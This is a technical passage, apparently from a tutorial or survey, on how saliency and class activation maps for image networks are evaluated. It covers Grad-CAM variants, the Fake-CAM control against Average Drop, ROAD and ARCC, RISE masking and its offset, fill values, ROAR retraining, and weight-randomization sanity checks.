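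They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. One set joined pieces of ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other. The score was the size of the map in the blind strip relative to the whole map, with size measured as the square root of the summed squares:

| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
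|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The square root makes these numbers look larger than they are. A uniform map would score 49% rather than 24%, and Grad-CAM's 22% corresponds to only about 5% of the summed squares. Grad-CAM's error is therefore modest, while Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map. HiResCAM has the opposite error, since its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although much of that area could influence the network.

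Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem can arise before any training. They considered a network with one layer of more than 20 random filters and no connections from the lower half of its maps. Random weights make Grad-CAM's weighted sum negative about as often as positive, and the ReLU removes the negative values. The expected map is therefore positive wherever the image has content, including the lower half, which the network cannot use. Grad-CAM still passes the standard check in which researchers randomize a trained network's weights. Passing that check therefore does not guarantee a map marks the right places.

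The averaging distorts the map more when the target is a hidden unit. Suppose Grad-CAM is applied to channel 87 at a single location, using the maps of the layer below. If the channel has 3-by-3 filters and the maps below have 14 by 14 cells, the unit takes input from 9 cells of each map, and the derivative is zero at the other 187. Averaging gives each channel the same weight at all 196 cells, so the result can have high values far outside the unit's 3-by-3 window. Multiplying each activation by the derivative at its own cell avoids this.

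Overlap with labelled objects does not reveal such errors. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, using a ResNet variant for which HiResCAM is provably exact. Grad-CAM still had the higher mean IoU with the objects, 31.8% against 29.1%. Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks.

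Selvaraju and colleagues had already found a case of this kind with Grad-CAM. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on more varied test images rose from 82% to 90%. A map that highlighted stethoscopes might have looked more sensible, but it would have hidden the network's reliance on faces and hairstyles.

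### Average Drop and the map that shows everything

A different way to judge a map is to keep the regions it marks as important, hide the rest, and see whether the network still recognises the class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, turned this idea into two scores. They scale the map to values between 0 and 1 and multiply the image by it, pixel by pixel. Let $y_i$ be the network's confidence in the class on the full image $i$, and $o_i$ its confidence on the multiplied image. Over $N$ images,

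$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i},\qquad \text{Average Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1[o_i>y_i]$$

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. A rise is scored as a drop of zero, and the image counts toward the Average Increase. Low drops and frequent increases are supposed to indicate a good map.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used these scores to support Grad-CAM++, which weights the gradients so that smaller patches of activation remain visible in the map. On ImageNet with VGG-16, its Average Drop was 36.8%, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM, and its Average Increase was 17.1%, compared with 13.4%.

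Neither score penalises a map for keeping too much. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with a map they called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. It is a strict control because it is the same for every image, class and network. Multiplying an image by it barely changes the image or the network's confidence.

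They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. These are the results for VGG-16, in percent, with three further scores that Poppi and colleagues introduced in response:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
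| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |

(Score-CAM weights each channel by how the class score changes when the network sees the image only through that channel's enlarged map.)

Fake-CAM's Average Drop stayed below 0.4% on all six networks, which is nearly perfect. Its Average Increase was between 42% and 48%, which Poppi and colleagues also call almost ideal, though the maximum is 100%. One would expect a figure a little under half if the missing corner slightly raises or lowers the confidence more or less at random, since the score counts every rise, however small. Fake-CAM still had a higher Average Increase than all the real methods on four of the six networks, while Score-CAM did better on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

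These results also cast doubt on comparisons between real methods. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a much lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM, 12.8% against 33.0%, but its maps were twice as bright on average. Some of its advantage may come simply from letting through more of the image. Brightness cannot explain everything, because on VGG-16 Score-CAM had a lower drop than Grad-CAM++ even though Score-CAM's maps were dimmer.

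Scores from different papers also aren't comparable. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation set, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported an Average Drop of 46.6%, while Poppi and colleagues reported 66.4%.

### A penalty for size, and a way around it

Poppi and colleagues proposed to combine Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map over all pixels, so a map that highlights everything scores 100%. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method produces for the image after multiplication by the first. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with each arranged so that higher is better:

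$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac1{\text{Coherency}}+\frac1{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac1{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever any of its parts is. One part is 1 − complexity, and Fake-CAM's complexity is almost exactly 1, so its ADCC is 0.01%. Fake-CAM still gets a perfect coherency score, because its map never changes. It also ranked last on every network under Deletion, an existing score computed by removing the highest-rated pixels first.

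Some added scores are less useful. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which introduces another way of weighting the channels, reports ADCC together with the drop in confidence when the image is multiplied by 1 minus the map. For Fake-CAM, that multiplication removes all but one corner of the image, so the confidence collapses, as it should for an excellent map.

ADCC has its own weakness, because a constant map can score well. A map that equals 0.5 everywhere has a complexity of 0.5 and a coherency of 1. Multiplying an image by this map only dims it, and a network may well recognise a dimmed photograph. If the network's confidence does not fall, ADCC is $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$. If it falls by a fifth, ADCC is 0.71, well above Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16. A darker constant map would score even higher, as long as the network could still recognise the image.

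*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested such a map, called HalfCAM. Every pixel is 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1, which keep the rest at 0.5 when the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper compared HalfCAM, a map of random values and a map of ones with a single zero with established methods such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. The tests used 1,000 random ImageNet images and four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny). HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of the established methods. Two other scores, ROAD and ARCC, were low for all three trivial maps and high for the established methods.

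### Why ROAD and ARCC catch it

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, uses only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. An experimenter removes a fraction $k$ of the pixels, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and compares the network's confidence in the class:

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(f(x^{\text{least first}}_k)-f(x^{\text{most first}}_k)\Big)$$

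Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, starting with either the least or the most relevant. If a map ranks pixels well, the network's confidence stays high when the least relevant are removed first and falls quickly when the most relevant are. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so both orders are arbitrary and the difference in confidence between them should average close to zero.

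The "debias" part concerns the fill value. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. In their example, the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network retrained on such images can use the hole to classify them, so its accuracy does not fall and the good map gets a bad score. ROAD therefore fills the removed pixels from their surroundings, with some added noise, to make the hole harder to detect. Rong and colleagues found that retraining then made little difference to the results, and skipping it reduced computation by up to 99%.

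ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a compact map and a diffuse one get the same score if they rank the pixels in the same order. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which brings the low values much closer to the high ones. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while their own score, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC has the same formula as ADCC, with ROAD in place of $1-\text{Average Drop}$, so it is still lower for maps that highlight too much. For HalfCAM, a ROAD of 0.05 would give an ARCC of only $3/(1+2+20)=0.13$.

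Domeniconi and colleagues also checked the scores against known answers. They placed circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class so that only the shape distinguished them. They measured how well each score tracked the similarity between a map and the true outline across ten explanation methods. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset in which researchers can remove parts of a bird, ARCC and ROAD were about equal, and Average Drop was again last. The first test relies on the networks using the whole shape. A network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and a map that correctly marked only that corner would match the outline poorly.

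Average Drop is still common despite this. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on these methods and found Average Drop, ADCC and ROAD all in use, with no standard way of evaluating maps. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps, reports Average Drop, Average Increase and ADCC.

The controls used so far to test ROAD and ARCC are fairly easy, since neither a constant map nor a random one contains any information about where objects usually are. The fixed central blob from Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation test does contain such information, because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle. Removing the centre first would probably hurt the network's performance more than removing the edges first, which would give the blob a positive ROAD even though it depends on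 neither the network nor the image.

The same applies to a unit if its activation replaces the class confidence. Multiplying a dog photograph by a map of ones would leave channel 87's activation unchanged and give a perfect Average Drop. A proposed map of the channel's response therefore needs to beat the blob and the constant maps, and it is worth using only if it also improves on the channel's own enlarged activation map.

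## Random masking, from occluded patches to RISE

Covering part of an image and measuring how a unit's activation changes requires neither gradients nor class weights. This can also show whether channel 87, the invented "dog unit", responds to a dog's ear or to the whole head, which an activation map does not settle. Covering the ear, the muzzle and the lawn in turn shows which of them the channel's activation depends on.

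### One patch at a time

Zhou and colleagues worked this way in their 2014 study of two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned to classify objects from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs. For each unit, the researchers selected the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000 and made about 5,000 copies of each. In each copy, a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels covered a different spot, with neighbouring spots three pixels apart.

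The changes in activation across the copies give a map of where the unit is sensitive in that image. Zhou and colleagues shifted each map so that the unit's most active location lay in the centre, then averaged the maps over the unit's top images. The result is the unit's measured receptive field, the region it typically uses. They compared its width with the theoretical width, which depends only on the architecture (all widths are in pixels):

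| Layer | Theoretical width | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling layer (pool5) | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

Units in the last pooling layer of the scene network used a region about 72 pixels wide, give or take 20, although the architecture allows 195. That is only 14% of the available area, so an enlarged activation map is less misleading than the 195-pixel figure suggests. Even so, 72 pixels is about twice the width of the square that one cell covers in this layer's 6-by-6 maps.

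Zhou and colleagues also used the measured regions to prepare the images that crowd workers saw when naming each unit's theme. They cut the unit's top 60 images down to the parts that activated it, which makes a theme easier to see but also hides any context that the unit relies on. They added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit an answer. To compare the two networks, they counted only the units whose theme fitted more than 75% of the images. Among these, the later layers of the scene network had a larger share of units for whole objects and scenes than those of the object network. Later work replaced the workers with labelled images.

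Small patches can miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose channel 87 activates only if at least one of a dog's eyes is visible. Covering just one eye leaves the activation unchanged, so neither eye appears on the map. This could make measured receptive fields too small, because an 11-pixel patch covers only about 2% of a square 72 pixels wide.

Removing several regions together avoids this problem. In a separate experiment on class scores, Zhou and colleagues deleted segments of a scene one after another, each time choosing the segment whose removal lowered the correct class score least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The segments left just before that point were close to the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms, they included the bed in 87% of cases and a window in 21%.

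### How RISE builds a map

RISE hides about half of the image at once, in thousands of random combinations. Let $M$ be a mask with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and let $f(x\odot M)$ be the network's output after the mask multiplies the image $x$ pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

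$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb E_M\big[f(x\odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

To compute this, one needs the probability of each mask $m$ given that $\lambda$ is visible. It is zero if $m$ hides $\lambda$. Otherwise it is the mask's ordinary probability divided by the chance that $\lambda$ is visible. Since $m(\lambda)$ is already 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, both fit into one formula:

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]}\sum_m f(x\odot m)\;m(\lambda)\;P[M=m]$$

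There are far too many masks to sum over, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and estimates the sum:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb E[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

The map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the output it produced. A region is bright if the output tends to be high when that region is visible.

Hiding each pixel independently would produce speckled images, and small scattered changes can alter a network's output erratically. It would also allow $2^{50{,}176}$ different masks for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues instead fill a 7-by-7 grid with ones and zeros with equal probability and smoothly enlarge it to 256 by 256 pixels. They then cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset, so the cell borders fall in different places each time. Pixels near a border are dimmed rather than fully hidden, so the map is a weighted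 average that only approximates the conditional average in the definition. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

One example in the RISE paper is a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The saliency map for "sheep" covered the white sheep, and the map for "cow" covered a black one.

In this formula, $f$ need not be a class score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that hide parts of the input, notes that such methods can also explain a hidden layer or any other node. For channel 87, $f$ could be the activation at one location, or the peak or average of its activation map. The choice affects the result. If a photograph shows two dogs and $f$ is the peak, hiding one dog may leave $f$ unchanged because the other still produces the peak.

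A researcher can use the same masked images for every unit. After running the network on 4,000 of them, the researcher can, with little further work, compute a map for each channel in the layer and check whether channel 87's map differs from those of other channels on the same photograph.

### The offset in a RISE map

A RISE value is an average output, which is different from the change that a region causes. Suppose an experimenter divides a photograph into two halves and records a unit's activation for each combination:

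| Visible part | Activation |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 |
| Left half only | 0.8 |
| Right half only | 0.1 |
| Both halves | 0.9 |

RISE gives the left half $(0.8+0.9)/2=0.85$ and the right half $(0.1+0.9)/2=0.50$. Revealing the left half always adds 0.8, and revealing the right half always adds 0.1. The left half therefore has eight times the effect of the right half but less than twice its RISE value.

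The right half scores well because the left half is also visible in half of the masks that show the right one. Every region benefits in this way from whatever else is visible. If $p$ is the chance that a region is visible, splitting the mean output into the masks that show the region and those that hide it gives

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb E[f]+(1-p)\,\Delta(\lambda),\qquad \Delta(\lambda)=\mathbb E[f\,|\,M(\lambda)=1]-\mathbb E[f\,|\,M(\lambda)=0]$$

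The first term is an offset that is the same for every region. In the example it is 0.45, the mean of the four activations. Subtracting it leaves 0.40 and 0.05, which are half the true effects because $p$ is one half. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) derives a matching result for linear models, where RISE equals the gradient times the input up to a multiplicative and an additive constant. In the example, those constants are 0.5 and 0.45.

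For units that are not linear, random masking can differ from both the gradient and the removal of single pixels. The three-pixel unit from the account of gradient saliency had an activation of 5, and hiding its first pixel changed nothing because another hidden neuron switched on. Running that unit on all eight combinations of visible and zeroed pixels gives these values for $\Delta$:

| Measure | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
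|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Fall in activation when only this pixel is hidden | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Average effect over random masks ($\Delta$) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Random masking detects that pixel 1 matters, which hiding that pixel alone does not. Its value of 1 for pixel 3 is harder to interpret because it averages two opposite effects. Revealing pixel 3 lowers the activation by 2 if pixel 1 is visible and raises it by 4 if pixel 1 is hidden. When each region is hidden independently with probability 1/2, $\Delta$ is the Banzhaf value from game theory. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this value gives equal weight to every combination of the other regions. Most of these combinations look quite unlike the photograph under study.

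The offset does not change the ranking of the pixels, so it does not affect scores that use only the ranking. It matters when a researcher compares values between units or keeps every pixel above a fixed fraction of the maximum. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes the offset, but a unit whose output does not depend on the image would then get a full-contrast map made entirely of sampling noise.

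Some of that noise comes from the offset. With 4,000 masks that each show a given region with probability 0.5, the share of masks showing that region varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6% of its expected value. If the output is always 0.9, RISE values will scatter by about 0.014 from region to region even though no region matters. Subtracting the mean output from each $f(x\odot M_i)$ before weighting the masks prevents this scatter.

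Sampling noise can make RISE maps inconsistent. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, computed RISE maps for ResNet-50 three times with independent sets of 32,768 masks, four times the recommended number. By their criterion, the three maps agreed for only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet images, but they chose the cut-off partly by eye, so the exact share means little. For a photograph of several goldfish, the three maps differed when each grid cell had a 50% chance of being visible, but were consistent when the chance was 10%. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at 50% some goldfish was nearly always visible, so the class score stayed high whatever the mask. The offset is then large and the differences between regions are small.

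### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores for judging any map that ranks pixels. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the map has found the pixels the network relies on, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

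On the ImageNet validation images, RISE beat the three methods they compared it with on both scores:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

The sliding window covers one 64-by-64 square at a time. LIME hides random combinations of irregular segments and fits a linear model to the outputs. For VGG-16, RISE is ahead of LIME on deletion by only 0.003, about the same as the spread between repeated runs of RISE. Its gains on insertion are clearer.

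These scores somewhat favor RISE, because both the method and the scores run the network on partly hidden images. A third test, the pointing game, avoids this bias by counting how often the highest point of a map falls inside a box that people drew around the object. On PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG-16, against 80.0% for the best competitor. With ResNet-50 it scored 88.9%, slightly behind class activation mapping at 90.6%.

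The deletion and insertion metrics can track a unit's activation instead of the class probability. Activations have no fixed upper limit, so curves from different units are comparable only after each curve is divided by its unit's activation on the full image.

### Fill values and unfamiliar images

A partly masked photograph looks unlike anything in the training set. If the output falls when an experimenter greys out a dog's head, the cause could be the loss of the head or the addition of a grey patch. Petsiuk and colleagues note that adding an oval region to a plain canvas may lead a network to detect a balloon, so their insertion test starts from a blurred image. Their deletion test fills the removed regions with a constant colour, because networks often recognise small blurred regions from what remains around them.

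*Explaining by Removing* lists other options, such as extending the neighbouring pixels or having a generative model paint in something plausible. It also points out that blurring removes too little from large smooth objects such as mountains. Filling a region with a constant colour changes nothing if the region already has that colour, so masking with black cannot show that a unit responds to a dog's black coat.

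*Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates the dependence with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With reference values $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each input half of the credit. With $(1,0)$, the second input gets all the credit, because only the second input differs from its reference. Both attributions are correct for their own reference values.

In photographs, the choice of fill can reverse a conclusion. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps with black, grey, white, blurred and average-colour fills. For one photograph of a bird, changing the fill moved the emphasis from the left wing to the feet. They also compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map by removing the most relevant pixels first. On photographs of flamingos, which method scored better depended on whether the fill was the average colour or blur.

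They conclude that methods of this kind should not be used in practice. This seems too strong, because the reversals they show are for individual images, and Petsiuk and colleagues' averages over the ImageNet validation set barely changed between runs. But a claim about a unit often rests on a few photographs, where results are least stable.

A fixed fill also causes problems when researchers rank whole methods. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. With the average colour as fill, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01 when they retrained the network and 0.01 when they did not. Among the four variants they plotted, one version of integrated gradients came last in one order and first in the other. With ROAD's less conspicuous fill,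 the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58, still well short of full agreement.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost to masking comes from the network's unfamiliarity with masked images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.5%. The masked photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

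Their proposed remedy is ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain. For each explanation method, the experimenter:

1. computes a map for every training and test image;
2. replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour;
3. trains new networks from scratch on each damaged training set, five times over;
4. measures their accuracy on the damaged test images.

Lower accuracy counts in the method's favour, because its map has removed information that even a retrained network cannot recover.

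Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

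ROAR also includes two controls that do not depend on the network. One ranks the pixels at random, and the other uses a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.5 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 |
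| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both did far better than random. They compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking, and squaring a single gradient map helped only slightly.

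Without the random control, a researcher could have taken a fall from 76.7% to 66.8% as a sign that the pixels ranked highest by the gradient were important. But a result worse than random does not prove that a map is uninformative, because the shape of the region it removes can reveal the class, while randomly removed pixels do not. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from such maps, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

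Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. The test also uses a new network, which may rely on different features from the network that the maps describe.

This second limit rules out ROAR for individual units. Retraining from scratch produces new channels, so channel 87 in the retrained network doesn't correspond to channel 87 in the original. To study a unit, the experimenter has to keep the network fixed, make the masked images less strange with a fill like ROAD's, and then check whether the map stays much the same with a different fill.

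### Why blurred maps do well

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left the reason for later research. A result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) hints that smoothness may be part of it. The paper's method did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, and smoothing the method's maps closed the gap.

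Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this directly by blurring the maps from several methods, including the Sobel control, on three datasets. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Before blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods.

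A small example from Song and colleagues shows how a map can lose all information about the network and score better on ROAR. Each image has two pixels, both random bits, and the correct label is the first bit. An explanation method marks the first pixel for half of all networks and the second pixel for the rest, so its maps show which kind of network it is explaining. ROAR removes the marked pixel, which destroys the label information only half of the time. If the method instead marks the first pixel for every network, its maps no longer carry any information about the network, but removing the marked pixel always destroys the label information and the method gets a perfect score. A map can therefore score well on ROAR by marking pixels that contain information about the label, whether or not the network used them.

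Blurring averages neighbouring values, which could also improve a map by suppressing noise and making a real pattern easier to use. A better ROAR score cannot show whether this has happened.

The result also changes what a random ranking should look like. Song and colleagues compared random single pixels with one random rectangle of the same total area on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. With 90% of the area removed, retrained networks still reached 62.0% accuracy when the pixels were scattered, but only 5.3% when they formed a rectangle. Neither control uses information from the network, but scattered pixels leave a sample of every part of the bird, while a large rectangle usually hides it altogether. A method that produces compact maps therefore needs to beat random blocks. Hooker and colleagues had compared SmoothGrad-Squared only with random pixels and edges, so it is unknown how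 much of its large advantage would remain against blocks.

### RISE as a common yardstick

RISE needs only an input image and a number that the network outputs, so it can be applied in the same way to networks with very different structures. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used it to test whether differences between explanations come from the networks or from the explanation methods.

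They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, from images of 64 by 64 pixels. Two were convolutional. The other two were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use learned attention weights to pass information between them. Each network got the explanation method that best suited its structure. This was Grad-CAM for three of them and, for the transformer called ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers. Then Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four. They repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, where the networks had to tell defective objects from good ones. The deletion scores were as follows (lower is better):

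| Network | Own method | Wafers, own method | Wafers, RISE | MVTec AD, own method | MVTec AD, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On the wafers, the four networks' explanations are almost equally faithful when RISE produces all of them. ViT-Tiny scores far higher than the others when each network is explained by its own method, so most of that gap came from the methods. On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did no better than a random ranking of pixels, which scored 0.498 and 0.508. Random blocks would have been a fairer control for such coarse maps, since zeroing scattered pixels disturbs the whole image.

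The fill value again affected the ranking. Zero is a natural choice for wafer maps because it stands for the background. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18 came first with a lower score of 0.559. They repeated only the networks' own methods with blur, so it is unclear whether RISE, which also zeroes pixels to make its maps, would have kept its lead.

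On MVTec AD, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with both methods, and its scores varied widely across the four networks it was tested on. A finer grid of masks did not reliably help. Jia and colleagues suspect that pretraining on ImageNet had given the networks more varied internal features. Another possibility is that a blacked-out patch on a metal nut or a piece of leather looks like a defect. The "defective" score would then stay high under almost every mask, as the goldfish score did, and the RISE map would be little but offset and noise. Jia and colleagues did not try other fill values for RISE on these photographs.

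The same could happen with a single unit. A channel that responds to blotches or soft edges may be more active on masked photographs than on the originals, and its RISE map would then reflect the masks. Before using RISE to compare channel 87 with a unit in another architecture, a researcher should record both units' activations on an image containing only the fill value and on masked photographs without dogs. If either unit responds strongly to these images, the researcher should use a different fill for its map.

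## Randomizing weights and labels to test saliency maps

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise which answer went with which picture. If a map looks the same for these networks as for the properly trained one, it is not evidence of what training produced.

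### Replacing the weights from the top down

The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. For cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues drew new random weights for the layer that produces the class scores and recomputed the saliency maps. They then moved down through the network, randomizing one block at a time and leaving everything above it random, until they had randomized all 17. In a separate version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They repeated both versions on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

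Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer was randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, stayed much the same. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. For one network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided maps from the trained version and an entirely random version were virtually indistinguishable.

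The evidence against Guided Grad-CAM is weaker than the evidence against guided backpropagation. A reviewer of the submitted paper noticed that the maps for the two methods looked identical, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero, which should have made the Guided Grad-CAM map zero too. If the same mistake affected the measurements, the result for Guided Grad-CAM only repeats the result for guided backpropagation. The failure of guided backpropagation is well supported because it matches Nie and colleagues' proof that the method can redraw an image with untrained filters.

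### Signs, black pixels and flat windows

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two orders agree. They computed it once with the signs of the values and once without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps, in this case 5 pixels wide, and compares what it finds there:

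$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2\,\bar A\,\bar B}{c_1+\bar A^2+\bar B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,v_{AB}}{c_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the means of the two maps inside the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, $v_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The last measure correlates the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges inside each cell of 16 by 16 pixels.

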